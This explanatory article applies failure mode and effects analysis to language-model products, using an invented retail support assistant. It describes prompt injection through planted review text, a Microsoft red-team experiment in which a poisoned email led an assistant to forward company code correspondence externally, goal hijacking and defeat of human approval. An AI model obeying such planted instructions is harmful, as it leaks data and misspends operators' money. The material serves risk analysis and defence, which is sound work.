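# Failure mode and effects analysis of language-model and generative AI applications

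## How an FMEA works and what it is applied to here

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a reliability engineering method for finding the ways a system can fail before it fails. A team divides the system into parts or functions and records on a worksheet how each one can go wrong and what would follow. They rate each failure for how bad it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then use the ratings to decide which ones to address first. The method was developed for weapons and spacecraft, and car makers and hospitals later adopted it. Since 2023, teams have also applied it to chatbots, copilots and other products built around language models. Using a language model to write an FMEA of something else, such as a gearbox, is a separate subject.

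IBM's *What is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)?* says the US military developed the method in the 1940s, while the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide for military contractors, credits NASA. Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a military standard whose scope section excludes software. The push to use FMEA in medicine came in 2001, when the body that accredits US hospitals began to require a yearly risk assessment of one high-risk procedure. It did not insist on FMEA but clearly expected it, according to *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (Huq, Fraass and colleagues, 2016), which adapts FMEA to radiotherapy for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The American and German car industries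 issued a joint FMEA handbook in 2019.

### Filling in the worksheet

The team first breaks the system down. The Department of Defense allowed teams to do this by listing either the physical items or their functions, meaning the output each item is meant to produce. It recommended listing functions when a system is too complex to break down item by item. Radiotherapy teams break down a process instead, which Huq and colleagues draw as a tree whose trunk runs from the patient's arrival to the end of treatment. They expect a team to redraw the tree as it works, to find a level of detail that shows the steps without obscuring how they connect.

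The next step is to identify the failure modes, which are the ways a part or function can fail to do what it should. A failure mode is distinct from its cause and its effect. The Department of Defense gave analysts a list of failures to consider for every function: starting too early, failing to start, working only intermittently, failing to stop, losing its output, or delivering degraded output. It also required contractors to write down beforehand what would count as a failure of each output, with allowable limits, which takes one line for a voltage regulator.

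For each failure mode the team then traces causes and effects. Suppose a radiotherapy patient lies in the wrong position relative to the beam. Huq and colleagues list misaligned lasers, a distracted therapist, poor notes in the chart and movement of the patient's organs among the possible causes. The consequences run from negligible to severe, depending on how far off the patient is and what lies next to the tumour. In the military version the analyst records effects at several levels: on the part itself, on the assembly above it and on the whole system. The analyst also treats each failure as the only one in the system, unless nobody could detect it, in which case a second failure on top of it needs examining too. (System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from unsafe interactions instead.)

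Most worksheets also have a column for existing controls, the measures that prevent a failure or catch it before it does harm. Teams differ on whether to count these controls in the ratings. Huq and colleagues rated every failure as if no specific checks existed, so that a misplaced or useless check could not make a failure look less risky than it was. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine physicists from Ontario cancer centres assumed the routine checks were running but left out one further check, whose value they wanted to assess. The same failure can get quite different ratings under these two conventions, so ratings are hard to interpret if the worksheet doesn't state which controls they assume.

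Then the team rates each row, usually from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- **Severity (S)** is how bad the effect is, with 10 the worst.
- **Occurrence (O)** is how often the failure or its cause arises, with 10 the most frequent.
- **Detection (D)** is how likely the failure is to escape notice before it does harm. A high number means poor detection, which trips up many newcomers.

One failure mode can need several rows, one for each cause. A patient in the wrong position suffers the same harm whether a laser or a therapist caused the error, so S stays the same, but the two causes differ in how often they arise and how easily someone spots them. Rangel and colleagues report that the Ontario physicists disagreed more about detectability (D) than about severity or occurrence, even after discussion.

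To rank the rows, the team multiplies the ratings into a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The risk priority number (RPN), the product of the ratings, ranges from 1 to 1,000. Huq and colleagues sort the worksheet once by RPN and once by severity. They mark roughly the top 20–25% of steps by RPN, plus every step with a severity of 8 or higher. Multiplying ratings has known defects, and the 2019 automotive handbook uses a lookup table instead.

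The team then takes measures against the failures. Huq and colleagues rank such measures by strength. Forcing functions, such as an interlock that makes the wrong action impossible, come first and automation second. Independent double checks are in the middle, and training is last, though they still call it essential. Preventing a failure lowers O, and catching it lowers D. Severity usually stays the same unless a redesign limits the damage.

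Finally, the team rates the rows again, because a redesign can introduce new hazards. By then it may have incident reports, audits and near-miss records to compare with its original estimates.

IBM distinguishes several types of FMEA. A design FMEA examines a product before production begins, and a process FMEA examines the steps of making it. FMECA adds a criticality analysis, which ranks failures by severity and likelihood together. In the 1980 standard, the FMEA itself sorted failures by severity alone, so the criticality analysis added likelihood. A modern FMEA worksheet with an occurrence column already includes part of this analysis, and people use the two names loosely.

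### One row from a hospital

In one published example, an Israeli hospital changed how it supplied potassium chloride, a drug given by infusion to patients short of potassium. Nurses had been diluting a concentrate that can kill if given incorrectly, and the hospital wanted to replace it on most wards with ready-to-use solutions. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology as a tool* (Ofek, Magnezi and colleagues, 2016) examines what could go wrong with the replacement. The highest-scoring row of its analysis follows.

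| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The infusion solution is wrong for the patient's condition |
| Cause | The new solution may be contraindicated in certain conditions |
| Effect | Excess sodium, raised blood volume and pressure, and fluid in the lungs in patients on restricted fluids, such as those with heart or kidney insufficiency |
| Severity | 6 |
| Occurrence | 10 |
| Detection | 10 |
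| RPN | 6 × 10 × 10 = 600 |
| Action | In emergencies that call for high doses, the pharmacy supplies a custom-made solution on a doctor's prescription |

The team had set a cut-off of 300, so this row required action. About four months into the new policy, a one-day survey found 28 patients on intravenous potassium chloride, one of whom had received an unsuitable solution. That is reassuring, but 28 patients on one day are weak evidence about a rare failure.

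The severity rating of 6 looks low for an effect that includes fluid in the lungs, at least under the military rule of rating the worst potential consequence. The worksheet also has no column for existing controls and no second rating. If a pharmacist's check lowered D from 10 to 4 (an invented figure), a second rating would put the RPN at 240, below the cut-off, even though the wrong solution would be chosen just as often and would be just as harmful to any patient who received it.

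Small errors also matter when a threshold decides which failure modes get attention. Ofek and colleagues rate confusion in the storage area 4, 5 and 9 and report an RPN of 324, but the product of those ratings is 180, which is below the threshold. One of the ratings may be a misprint, since 4 × 9 × 9 is 324.

### Putting probabilities behind the ratings

The occurrence rating of 10 in the potassium row does not show how often the failure happens. The radiotherapy scale of Huq and colleagues gives a percentage for each rating.

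| Rating | Occurrence: how often the failure arises | Detection: chance that it goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | under 0.2% | 2% |
| 6 | under 0.5% | 5% |
| 7 | under 1% | 10% |
| 8 | under 2% | 15% |
| 9 | under 5% | 20% |
| 10 | over 5% | over 20% |

The occurrence scale runs from under 0.01% to over 5%, and the scale for the chance of a failure going unnoticed runs from under 0.01% to over 20%. Severity is defined only in words, with 1 meaning no effect, 2 inconvenience, 5 limited toxicity or an underdosed tumour, and 10 catastrophe. The task group had tried more specific descriptions and found them harder to use.

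Huq and colleagues describe the scales as closer to logarithmic than linear. A failure rated 10 for occurrence is at least 500 times as frequent as one rated 1. Other industries assign the ratings to different frequencies. Johnson's *FMECA* reproduces a car-industry scale on which 10 means one failure in 2 and 1 means one in 1,500,000. A failure that occurs 6% of the time is therefore rated 10 in radiotherapy but falls between 7 and 8 on the car-industry scale.

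So RPNs are hard to compare between teams. A group at Johns Hopkins University, using a slightly different scoring system, found 159 failure modes in its radiotherapy service and gave none an RPN above 160, far below Huq and colleagues' highest. The ratings are also not measurements, despite the percentages. Where a clinic has no data, its staff estimate from near misses and anecdotes, and for D they rely largely on expert opinion.

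Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) applied this scale to machine learning in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*. Their example adds a worksheet step, with an input and an output, for a model that marks organs or lesions on a scan for a physician to interpret. A hardware failure gets an RPN of 5 and an unsuitable input gets 30. An unreliable model gets 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, for an RPN of 240. They deliberately chose a cautious 10 because the model's robustness has not been established, and they warn against using any of these figures as a reference. The step fits into the worksheet fairly easily, but its output is an outline that a physician can compare with the image, whereas a language model can return almost any text.

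### The parts of a language-model application

A language-model application is a product built around a language model, and the model is only one of its parts. The running example is a retailer's support assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a month, answers policy questions from retrieved documents and can issue refunds. The example and all its figures are invented.

Suppose a customer writes that a pair of boots arrived with a split seam and asks for a refund. An automatic classifier called a content filter checks the message for unwanted material. A retrieval component searches the retailer's policy documents for relevant passages. The application combines those passages with the message and the developers' standing instructions, which set out the assistant's role and limits, and sends everything to the model.

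The model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It builds its output a fragment at a time, usually with some randomness, so two customers with the same complaint may get different answers. The output can be a reply or a call to a tool, which is an external function (here, the one that pays refunds). Another filter checks the reply before the customer sees it, and some conversations go to a reviewer on the retailer's staff.

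Either a design FMEA or a process FMEA fits this system. A design FMEA would examine how each part can fail. A process FMEA would follow the refund request from the first message to the payment, including the work done by staff, and would be more likely to identify a problem such as a reviewer's backlog of 400 conversations.

For example, the function of retrieval is to supply the current policy. One failure mode is that it supplies last year's returns policy, perhaps because nobody removed the old file. The local effect is a wrong passage in the model's input. At the next level up, the customer reads a wrong deadline. The end effect is that the customer loses a refund or the retailer pays one it did not owe. The model could also give the same wrong deadline after retrieving the correct document. The two failures look the same to the customer, but they need separate rows because deleting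 the old file fixes only the first.

The number of failures an occurrence rating represents depends on volume. If occurrence is measured per conversation, a failure rate of 0.01%, the bottom of the medical scale, would affect 5 of the assistant's 50,000 conversations each month, and a rate of 5% would affect 2,500.

Writing down what counts as a failure, a long-standing FMEA requirement, comes earlier and is harder. It is manageable for the refund tool, which should refund the right amount for the right order to a customer who is entitled to it. A statement about the returns deadline can be checked against the policy document. Much of what the assistant writes, such as an apology, a guess at why the seam split, or advice on gluing it, can't be checked against any document, so somebody has to decide what would make it wrong before anyone can rate it.

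## Hallucination, prompt injection, harmful output and tool misuse as failure modes

Lists of what can go wrong with a language-model application often include hallucination, prompt injection, harmful output and tool misuse. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), for example, includes hallucination, prompt injection and faulty tool calls among its 15 failure modes. Hallucination is output that is stated as fact but is false or unsupported by its source. Prompt injection is text in a model's input, either from a user or in a document the model reads, that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Harmful output ranges from insults to dangerous advice. Tool misuse is a call to an external function that is wrong, unauthorized or made with wrong arguments. The four are hard to list together in a worksheet because only hallucination and tool misuse are ways in which a function fails, while prompt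 injection is a cause and harmful output is partly an effect.

Reliability engineers don't fully agree on what "failure mode" means, and their disagreement predates chatbots. In FIDES's *Definitions*, the glossary of a reliability guide, a failure mode is one of the possible states of an item that fails at a required function, and a cause is the circumstances that led to that state. IISE's *Z94.16*, an industrial engineers' glossary, defines the mode as "the effect by which a failure is observed", such as an open or short circuit. PTC, a software vendor, uses the term for the type of defect, its consequence or the way someone observes it. The disagreement causes little trouble in electronics, where engineers recognise an open circuit whichever definition they use.

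For generated output, the most useful way to define a failure mode is by the function that fails. This is also the approach in the international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), whose stated purpose is to establish how items or processes might fail to perform their function. To test an entry, the analyst names the function and checks whether the entry describes a failure of that function, a cause of the failure or an effect of it.

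### Testing the four entries

The answering function of the retailer's support assistant is to tell customers what the current policy provides. If the assistant promises 60 days for returning boots and no supplied document mentions 60 days, that function has failed, and the failure mode is an unsupported claim. An answer that faithfully repeats an outdated policy is false but supported, and the function that failed is retrieval. If the assistant guesses 30 days without a document and is right, the claim is true but unsupported. The customer is not harmed, but a team that wants answers to rest on documents should still log a failure, since the next guess may be wrong.

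Prompt injection is a cause of several failure modes rather than a mode itself. When an attacker writes instructions into a product review, the application has not yet failed, but the text may later lead to a false answer, a leaked address or an unearned refund. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025), a paper from the Microsoft team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, traces injection to an agent's inability to tell instructions from data. A team could therefore reasonably list "obeys an instruction found in a document" as a failure mode, because it describes a function going wrong, but the attacker's text would still belong in the cause column. People use "prompt injection" for both the text and the agent's obedience to it. "Memory poisoning" has a similar double use, and Microsoft lists it as both an attack technique and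 a failure mode.

"Harmful" describes what happens to a reader, and the same text can hurt one reader and not another. For example, an assistant's recommendation of a solvent glue for a split seam is ordinary advice for most customers but bad advice for one who will use it in a room without a window. A team can keep the entry by rewriting it as a departure from a rule, such as "recommends a product on the restricted list". Anyone can then identify the failure mode from the text, and the harm moves to the effect column. But the worksheet then omits harmful replies that break no written rule.

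Tool misuse easily qualifies as a failure mode, since a refund call with the wrong order number is clearly a failure of the refund function. The cause may be a planted instruction or the model's own false claim. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of the risks of agentic systems, note that a hallucination can become an incorrect tool call and then influence later steps. Bryan and colleagues imagine an agent running a laboratory experiment that hallucinates too high a melting point, heats the material to that temperature and damages the equipment. They classify the accident as hallucination, but an analyst responsible for the heater would call it tool misuse.

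### One refund in three rows

In an invented example, a product review contains planted text saying that all boots qualify for a refund at any time. Retrieval passes the review to the model, which tells a customer whose refund period ended long ago that she is entitled to her money. The model then calls the refund tool, and the retailer pays $120.

| Where the analyst draws the boundary | Cause | Failure mode | Effect |
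|---|---|---|---|
| The answering step | Planted text in a retrieved review | States an entitlement that the policy does not contain | The refund step starts from a false entitlement |
| The refund step | False entitlement from the answering step | Calls the refund tool for an ineligible order | The payment system sends $120 |
| The assistant as a whole | Refund call for an ineligible order | Pays a refund that the retailer does not owe | The retailer loses $120 |

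All three rows are correct. The effect at one level is the mode at the next level up and the cause at the level after that. The 1980 military standard, *MIL-STD-1629*, allows for this with separate levels of effect. Problems arise when one worksheet mixes the levels by listing "prompt injection", "hallucination" and "tool misuse" as three equal rows.

Suppose the assistant wrongly issues 40 refunds in a month (again an invented figure). In 10 cases, planted text leads the model to state a false entitlement. In another 20, the model states a false entitlement with no attacker involved. In the last 10, it gets the policy right but refunds the wrong order. The mixed worksheet then lists 10 cases of prompt injection, 30 of hallucination and 40 of tool misuse, so 40 wrongful refunds are counted as 80 occurrences. If the retailer adds an automatic check on every refund, the team will lower the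 detection rating (D) in all three rows, counting the same check three times.

Real failure counts also overlap. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) describes language models that write diagnoses from streams of sensor data. Of 1,600 diagnoses, 113 scored poorly for grounding, meaning how well the data supported them. In 99 of these the model understated the severity of the problem, and in 97 it left out the specific sensor readings. The two counts add up to 196, so at least 83 of the 113 diagnoses had both faults. A worksheet with one row for each fault would need a note that most of the cases appear in both rows.

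### Omission

Lists centred on hallucination tend to miss omissions, such as leaving out a sensor reading. Bryan and colleagues, for instance, list hallucinations but not omissions. Suppose a customer asks about returning boots bought in a sale. The assistant correctly replies that she has 30 days but doesn't mention that sale items earn only store credit, so she posts the boots back expecting cash. A check for unsupported claims would find nothing wrong, because the policy supports everything the assistant said.

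To catch this, a team has to write down what a complete answer contains. One such rule, proposed in the sensor paper, is that the system should ask the model again if a diagnosis cites fewer than two numbers. The rule is crude, since a model could cite two irrelevant readings, but a program can apply it.

The Department of Defense's old checklist of failures, written for hardware, would have turned up omission as well. Applied to the answering function, it gives an assistant that:

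- answers before asking which order the customer means (starts too early)
- refuses a legitimate question (fails to start)
- gives the right deadline on some attempts and a wrong one on others (works intermittently)
- goes on to make promises nobody asked for (fails to stop)
- leaves out the store-credit rule (loses part of its output)
- replies too vaguely for the customer to act on (delivers degraded output).

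Hallucination would cover perhaps two of these six.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

Bryan and colleagues report that Microsoft carried out an FMEA of current and future agentic systems, in which a model plans steps, calls tools and acts on the results. According to Microsoft, its red team catalogued failures in the company's own agents, research and product groups vetted the list, and interviews with outside practitioners refined it. The paper lists 27 failure modes and classifies each as a security or safety failure, and as new to agents or already known from other AI systems. It also lists eight effects, including user harm, denial of service and loss of trust.

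The paper has no severity, occurrence or detection ratings, no RPN and no worksheet. It sets priorities only in passing remarks. In those remarks, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives through outside content such as a document or email, is "potentially the most significant failure mode", and an impostor agent will probably do less damage than a compromised one. Only the ten modes new to agents come with their own list of effects, and the six security modes among them all have the same six effects, so the lists don't help an analyst decide which of those six modes to fix first. The published paper therefore covers the first half of an FMEA, finding the failure modes, but does little to rate or prioritize them.

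The list also mixes effects and causes in with the failure modes. Organizational knowledge loss is listed as a mode, and knowledge loss is listed as an effect. The main impact of a "multi-agent jailbreak" is "agent compromise", which is another mode on the list. Incorrect permissions are a design fault that does no harm until something exploits it. Bryan and colleagues warn that the list is not exhaustive. It lacks omission, perhaps because they left out failures that agents merely inherit from their models, and a team that copies the list into its worksheet will leave omission out too.

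Adding ratings to a mixed list doesn't fix it. Syed and colleagues rate 12 agent failures, five as critical and seven as high, and call the ratings illustrative. One of their severity criteria is whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. An FMEA rates detection (D) separately, so multiplying their severity rating by D would count detectability twice.

The most useful part of Microsoft's paper for an FMEA team is a small experiment. The researchers built an email assistant with a memory and sent it one email instructing it to forward correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant followed that instruction for 4 of 10 later emails on the subject. The other six attempts failed because it hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the researchers changed the developers' instructions to encourage it to check its memory first, the attack's success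 rate rose above 80%. Ten emails are a small sample, but the mechanism is clear enough. An FMEA team that listed "fails to consult memory" and "memory poisoning" in separate rows would recommend fixing the first, which in this experiment roughly doubled the success rate of memory poisoning.

#### The 2026 revision

Microsoft published a second version of the taxonomy in June 2026. The first was largely a forecast. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the revision. First, free agent software had spread quickly, and an audit of one package, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities soon after its launch in January 2026. Second, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, had become common, and 99 vulnerabilities in related software became public in 2025. Third, agents that operate a computer through its screen had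 gone into production. Fourth, the red team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents, which confirmed some of the first version's predictions and refuted others, though the announcement doesn't specify which.

The revision adds seven modes. The last column below applies the functional test and is not Microsoft's.

| New entry | What happens | Column it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or tool definition from outside carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Cause |
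| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task turn the agent towards another goal | Mode |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions, and a coordinating agent accepts the claim unchecked | Mode |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Hidden text or images on the screen carry instructions | Cause |
| Session context contamination | Data planted early in a session biases later steps | Cause |
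| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the connection to tools, for example by altering a tool's description | Cause |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, the structure of its instructions or what triggers human approval | Mode |

Treating goal hijacking as its own mode corrects an earlier confusion of cause and mode. Microsoft concedes that the first version did not sufficiently separate how an attacker compromises an agent from the aim of redirecting its goal. But the revision also creates an overlap, since a poisoned tool description fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. Disclosure is a single mode whose effect depends on the system. In a simple chatbot it mostly embarrasses the company, while in an agent it shows an attacker which tools to target.

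Microsoft now reports how often attacks succeed, but in words rather than numbers. Its red team defeated human approval at "very high frequency", and succeeded with indirect injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency", often in combination. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't convert these phrases into occurrence ratings. The results also come from professionals attacking a system, and may be very different from what happens in ordinary use, such as at a retailer.

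### A taxonomy from recorded failures

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted 397 failures reported in research papers and 1,196 reported on GitHub into 65 types. They recorded each failure's type separately from who or what was responsible, the stage of the workflow and the capability involved.

A failed tool call shows why this separation helps. If the model invents an argument, Li and colleagues code the failure as tool misuse by the agent. If the request is valid but the outside service is down, they code it as an external tool failure. If the service returns malformed data and the agent doesn't check it, the responsibility may be mixed. A user might see the same error message in all three cases. Of the GitHub failures, 315 were external tool failures and 178 were tool misuse, so a worksheet that lists only "tool misuse" for tools would omit the more common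 problem. Li and colleagues also inspected 50 failures from the largest group and found a visible fix for 17. Of those, programmers fixed all ten external failures by changing something outside the agent, and four of the seven agent failures by changing the agent.

These counts are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many successful runs lie behind the 1,196 failures. Li and colleagues also point out that broken connections show up more readily in public bug reports than some of an agent's internal decisions do. After fixing their list of 65 failure types, the researchers tested it on 69 failures from later papers, and 68 fitted, though the list includes a few catch-all labels that make fitting easier. Two people independently coded 150 GitHub failures, and their agreement was 0.65 on type and 0.71 on responsibility, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the pilot, before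 the researchers had sharpened their definitions, agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4. If a team labels its rows with single words like "hallucination", its members will probably disagree about what belongs in each row.

### Wording a row

A workable row names a function, the deviation from it and the condition under which the deviation appears. The function comes from the decomposition of the system. Someone who doesn't know the cause should be able to see the deviation in the output or the logs. A tester should be able to recreate the condition.

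The condition under which a failure occurs is what teams most often need to add to the usual entries. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for weaknesses in models, defines a failure mode as a set of cases on which a model fails consistently, and uses nearby cases where the model succeeds to mark the limits. An entry that says only "hallucinates" doesn't specify these limits. Microsoft similarly advises developers to ask, for each category, whether it can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether a control would detect or prevent it.

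Reworded for the support assistant, with invented details, the four usual entries and omission become:

| Usual entry | Row: function, deviation, condition | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Answering refund requests: states an entitlement that the supplied policy does not contain, when the policy does not mention the item | The model fills the gap with a plausible rule |
| Prompt injection | Answering refund requests: states an entitlement that the supplied policy does not contain, when a retrieved review contains instructions | An attacker planted the text, and the model obeys it |
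| Harmful output | Advising on repairs: recommends a restricted product, when the customer asks for a home remedy | The developers' instructions omit the restricted list |
| Tool misuse | Issuing refunds: pays for the wrong order, when the customer has several orders | The model copies the wrong order number |
| Omission | Answering return questions: leaves out the store-credit rule, when the item was in a sale | The model passes over a footnote in the policy |

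The first two rows differ only in condition and cause, but a clearer policy document would fix only the first.

Each incident should then go into only one row. Li and colleagues' coding rule works here. It classifies an incident by the point where the defect entered, if the evidence shows it, and otherwise by the first visible sign of trouble. Under that rule, 20 of the 40 wrong refunds go in the first row, 10 in the second and 10 in the wrong-order row, so the total is 40 again. However, splitting the refunds makes each row look rarer. Forty refunds in 50,000 conversations is 0.08%, close to a 4 on the radiotherapy occurrence scale, while the separate rows come out nearer 2 or 3. A team that splits its rows should therefore also keep a total for each end effect, or a costly problem can fall below the threshold because its incidents are divided among three rows.

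Failure modes can be split without limit, since a customer can phrase a refund request in endless ways. Li and colleagues merged labels that described the same mechanism, and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy. For a worksheet, the remedy is probably the most practical of these criteria. Two conditions can share a row if the same control would deal with both equally well.

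## Rating severity when generated text can be put to any use

Once a team has worded its rows, it has to rate how bad each failure would be. If the assistant refunds the wrong order, the loss is the amount of the refund. A false sentence does no damage until someone acts on it, and the damage then depends on who acts and what they do. This leads to an argument that severity ratings make no sense for generated text:

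1. Severity belongs to the effect of a failure, not to the failure itself.
2. The effect of a text depends on who acts on it and how.
3. The developer can't list all the people who will act on the text, or everything they will do.
4. So a false text has no single severity rating.

FMEA normally assigns severity to a failure's effect, as in *From the Operating Theater to the Pathology Laboratory*, an FMECA of how a hospital moves tissue samples.

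The effect of a text depends on its reader, as with the advice on solvent glue. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users of language models, one participant's chatbot recommended sterilizing laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. Participants distinguished such answers from ordinary errors because asking again can't undo the damage. In an FMEA, both would count as wrong advice but have different severity ratings.

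*Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, addresses the difficulty of listing a generative model's uses. In a thread about the paper, Khlaaf wrote that the sheer number of applications had made the risks of such models intractable to evaluate.

A team can rate the severity of a failure in generated text only after deciding which use of the text it is rating. The same is true of hardware, since nobody can rate a snapped bolt without knowing whether it holds up a shelf or a brake. *Using Failure Mode, Effect and Criticality Analysis to Improve Safety*, an FMECA of a Covid vaccination campaign, also describes its scores as specific to their context and partly subjective. But engineers usually know where a bolt will go when they rate it, whereas a retailer may run a chatbot for years without learning what customers do with its answers.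 The team therefore needs a rule for choosing which use to rate.

### A wrong answer about airfares

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a customer's financial loss after a chatbot gave a wrong answer about airline policy. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a policy page that excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

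The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The fares and charges listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, and the difference comes from two C$10 arithmetic errors. Air Canada said it would comply, according to CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*.

The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may not have been based on a language model. Its failure is still the one listed in the support assistant's worksheet, stating an entitlement that the policy does not contain.

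The same answer would have had no effect on someone who was only comparing airlines. A passenger who had already flown at full fare would have wasted some time on a form. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice without the promised reduction, so the answer cost Moffatt several hundred dollars. The ruling then moved that loss to the airline. A worksheet that counted only the company's losses might have rated this failure close to 1 until the ruling, so the severity column should also state whose loss it covers.

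### Worst use or typical use

One rule is to rate the worst credible use, much as the 1980 military standard does for hardware. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* takes a similar approach. An emergency physician scored each error in summaries written by GPT-4 from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), using a scale adapted from one for actual harm. Raters who follow this rule only need to find one plausible bad outcome, rather than predict what most readers will do.

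It is hard to decide which harms are plausible. The support assistant will serve a one-in-10,000 customer about five times a month. Some customers will be spending the last of their money on boots, so a wrong returns deadline could plausibly leave someone unable to buy food. If the team rated severity by such cases, most rows would get an 8 or higher, and the ratings would no longer help it choose between them.

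Rating the typical use avoids this inflation but can overlook the people whom an answer would hurt most. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model acting as judge then scored the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, with 7 the safest. When the judge knew nothing about the user, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". The researchers then gave it profiles of imaginary users, written by people with experience in healthcare or financial advice. For highly vulnerable users, such as someone with a low income, heavy debts and little support, the same answers fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, they scored 5 to 6.

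Nobody checked the judge against human experts. Its scores also combine the likelihood and severity of harm with the safeguards in the answer, so the two-point drop doesn't reflect severity alone. But the drop appeared for all three models in both subjects, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

### Splitting the row or narrowing the application

If one answer is safe for some users and unsafe for others, the team could give each group its own row. It would then have to estimate how many users belong to each group, and the application often can't tell who is asking.

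Users don't solve this problem by saying more about themselves. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal facts to each question. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge given no information about the users. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to disclose. The two lists largely overlapped.

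Splitting a row works better when the application already has the relevant fact. The retailer's assistant can look up an order's value, so its team could use one row for orders under $200 and another for larger ones.

Khlaaf recommends restricting the use by design, by giving each AI system an operational design domain. The term is used for self-driving cars and means the specific conditions in which a system should work properly. Developers and auditors then have a limited set of conditions to assess. For the support assistant, the domain might cover orders and returns but exclude repairs. The team could delete the row about solvent glue, but it would need a new row for the assistant answering a repair question it should have refused.

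Limiting an application to a narrower subject doesn't necessarily limit how people use its output. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about the airline's own fares, presumably its intended use. Companies also can't count on customers to check the answers. Air Canada argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

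### Rating the action a reader would take

The tribunal asked whether Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer, whether that was reasonable and what it had cost. It reached its decision without listing every possible use of the answer. An FMEA team can rate severity in much the same way, by asking what a reasonable reader would do because of the text and what harm would follow. If an agent acts on the text before anyone reads it, the team can rate the agent's action, which may be irreversible.

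This is easiest when the readers have a known job. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* describes a system that prepares patient histories for clinicians. Its researchers rated an error as low severity if it left the overall interpretation of the history intact. A medium error could affect that interpretation and needed a clinician's correction, and a high one involved safety-critical information. (A team in Geneva has also built a severity scale for generated clinical text.)

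Hose, Handley and colleagues, in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, a paper in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, sorted errors by type and by clinical significance in two applications:

| | Chatbots answering patients | Tool writing notes of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Material tested | 27 medical queries | 11 simulated patient visits |
| Errors found | 45 | 66 |
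| Share that were omissions | 42% | 83% |
| Low significance | 50% | 55% |
| Moderate significance | 25% | 45% |
| High significance | 25% | None reported |

The note-writing tool made six errors per visit and the chatbots made fewer than two per query, but only the chatbots made errors of high significance. A team that ranked the two applications by error count would therefore start with the one whose errors were less serious. The samples are small, and the chatbot percentages must be rounded or based on a slightly different total, since half of 45 is not a whole number. Omission was the most common error in both applications, which is another reason to give it its own row.

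A severity rating should also leave out how likely the harm is. Under the grading instructions reproduced in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on safety training, a model judge instead considers both the likelihood and the severity of harm and gives a single "harmfulness severity" from 0 to 3. A score of 1 could therefore mean a likely minor harm or an unlikely severe one. If a team multiplied that score by an occurrence rating, it might count likelihood twice.

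Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, scored only the consequences of an answer. They asked a nurse to rate five chatbot answers from 1 to 5 for the harm to a patient who followed them. The researchers' automated risk checkers had commonly misjudged all five. The highest rating, a 3, went to an answer suggesting that medication or exercise could cure rheumatism, although experts had labelled that answer medically acceptable. Two answers that the experts had labelled inaccurate were rated 1 and 2. One nurse's ratings of five answers can't establish a pattern, but they illustrate how an answer labelled acceptable can be rated more harmful than one labelled inaccurate.

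The nurse's scale has a weakness when used for FMEA, because it gives a lower rating to an unclear answer that sends the patient to a doctor. An FMEA would normally treat the referral as a control and credit it under occurrence or detection.

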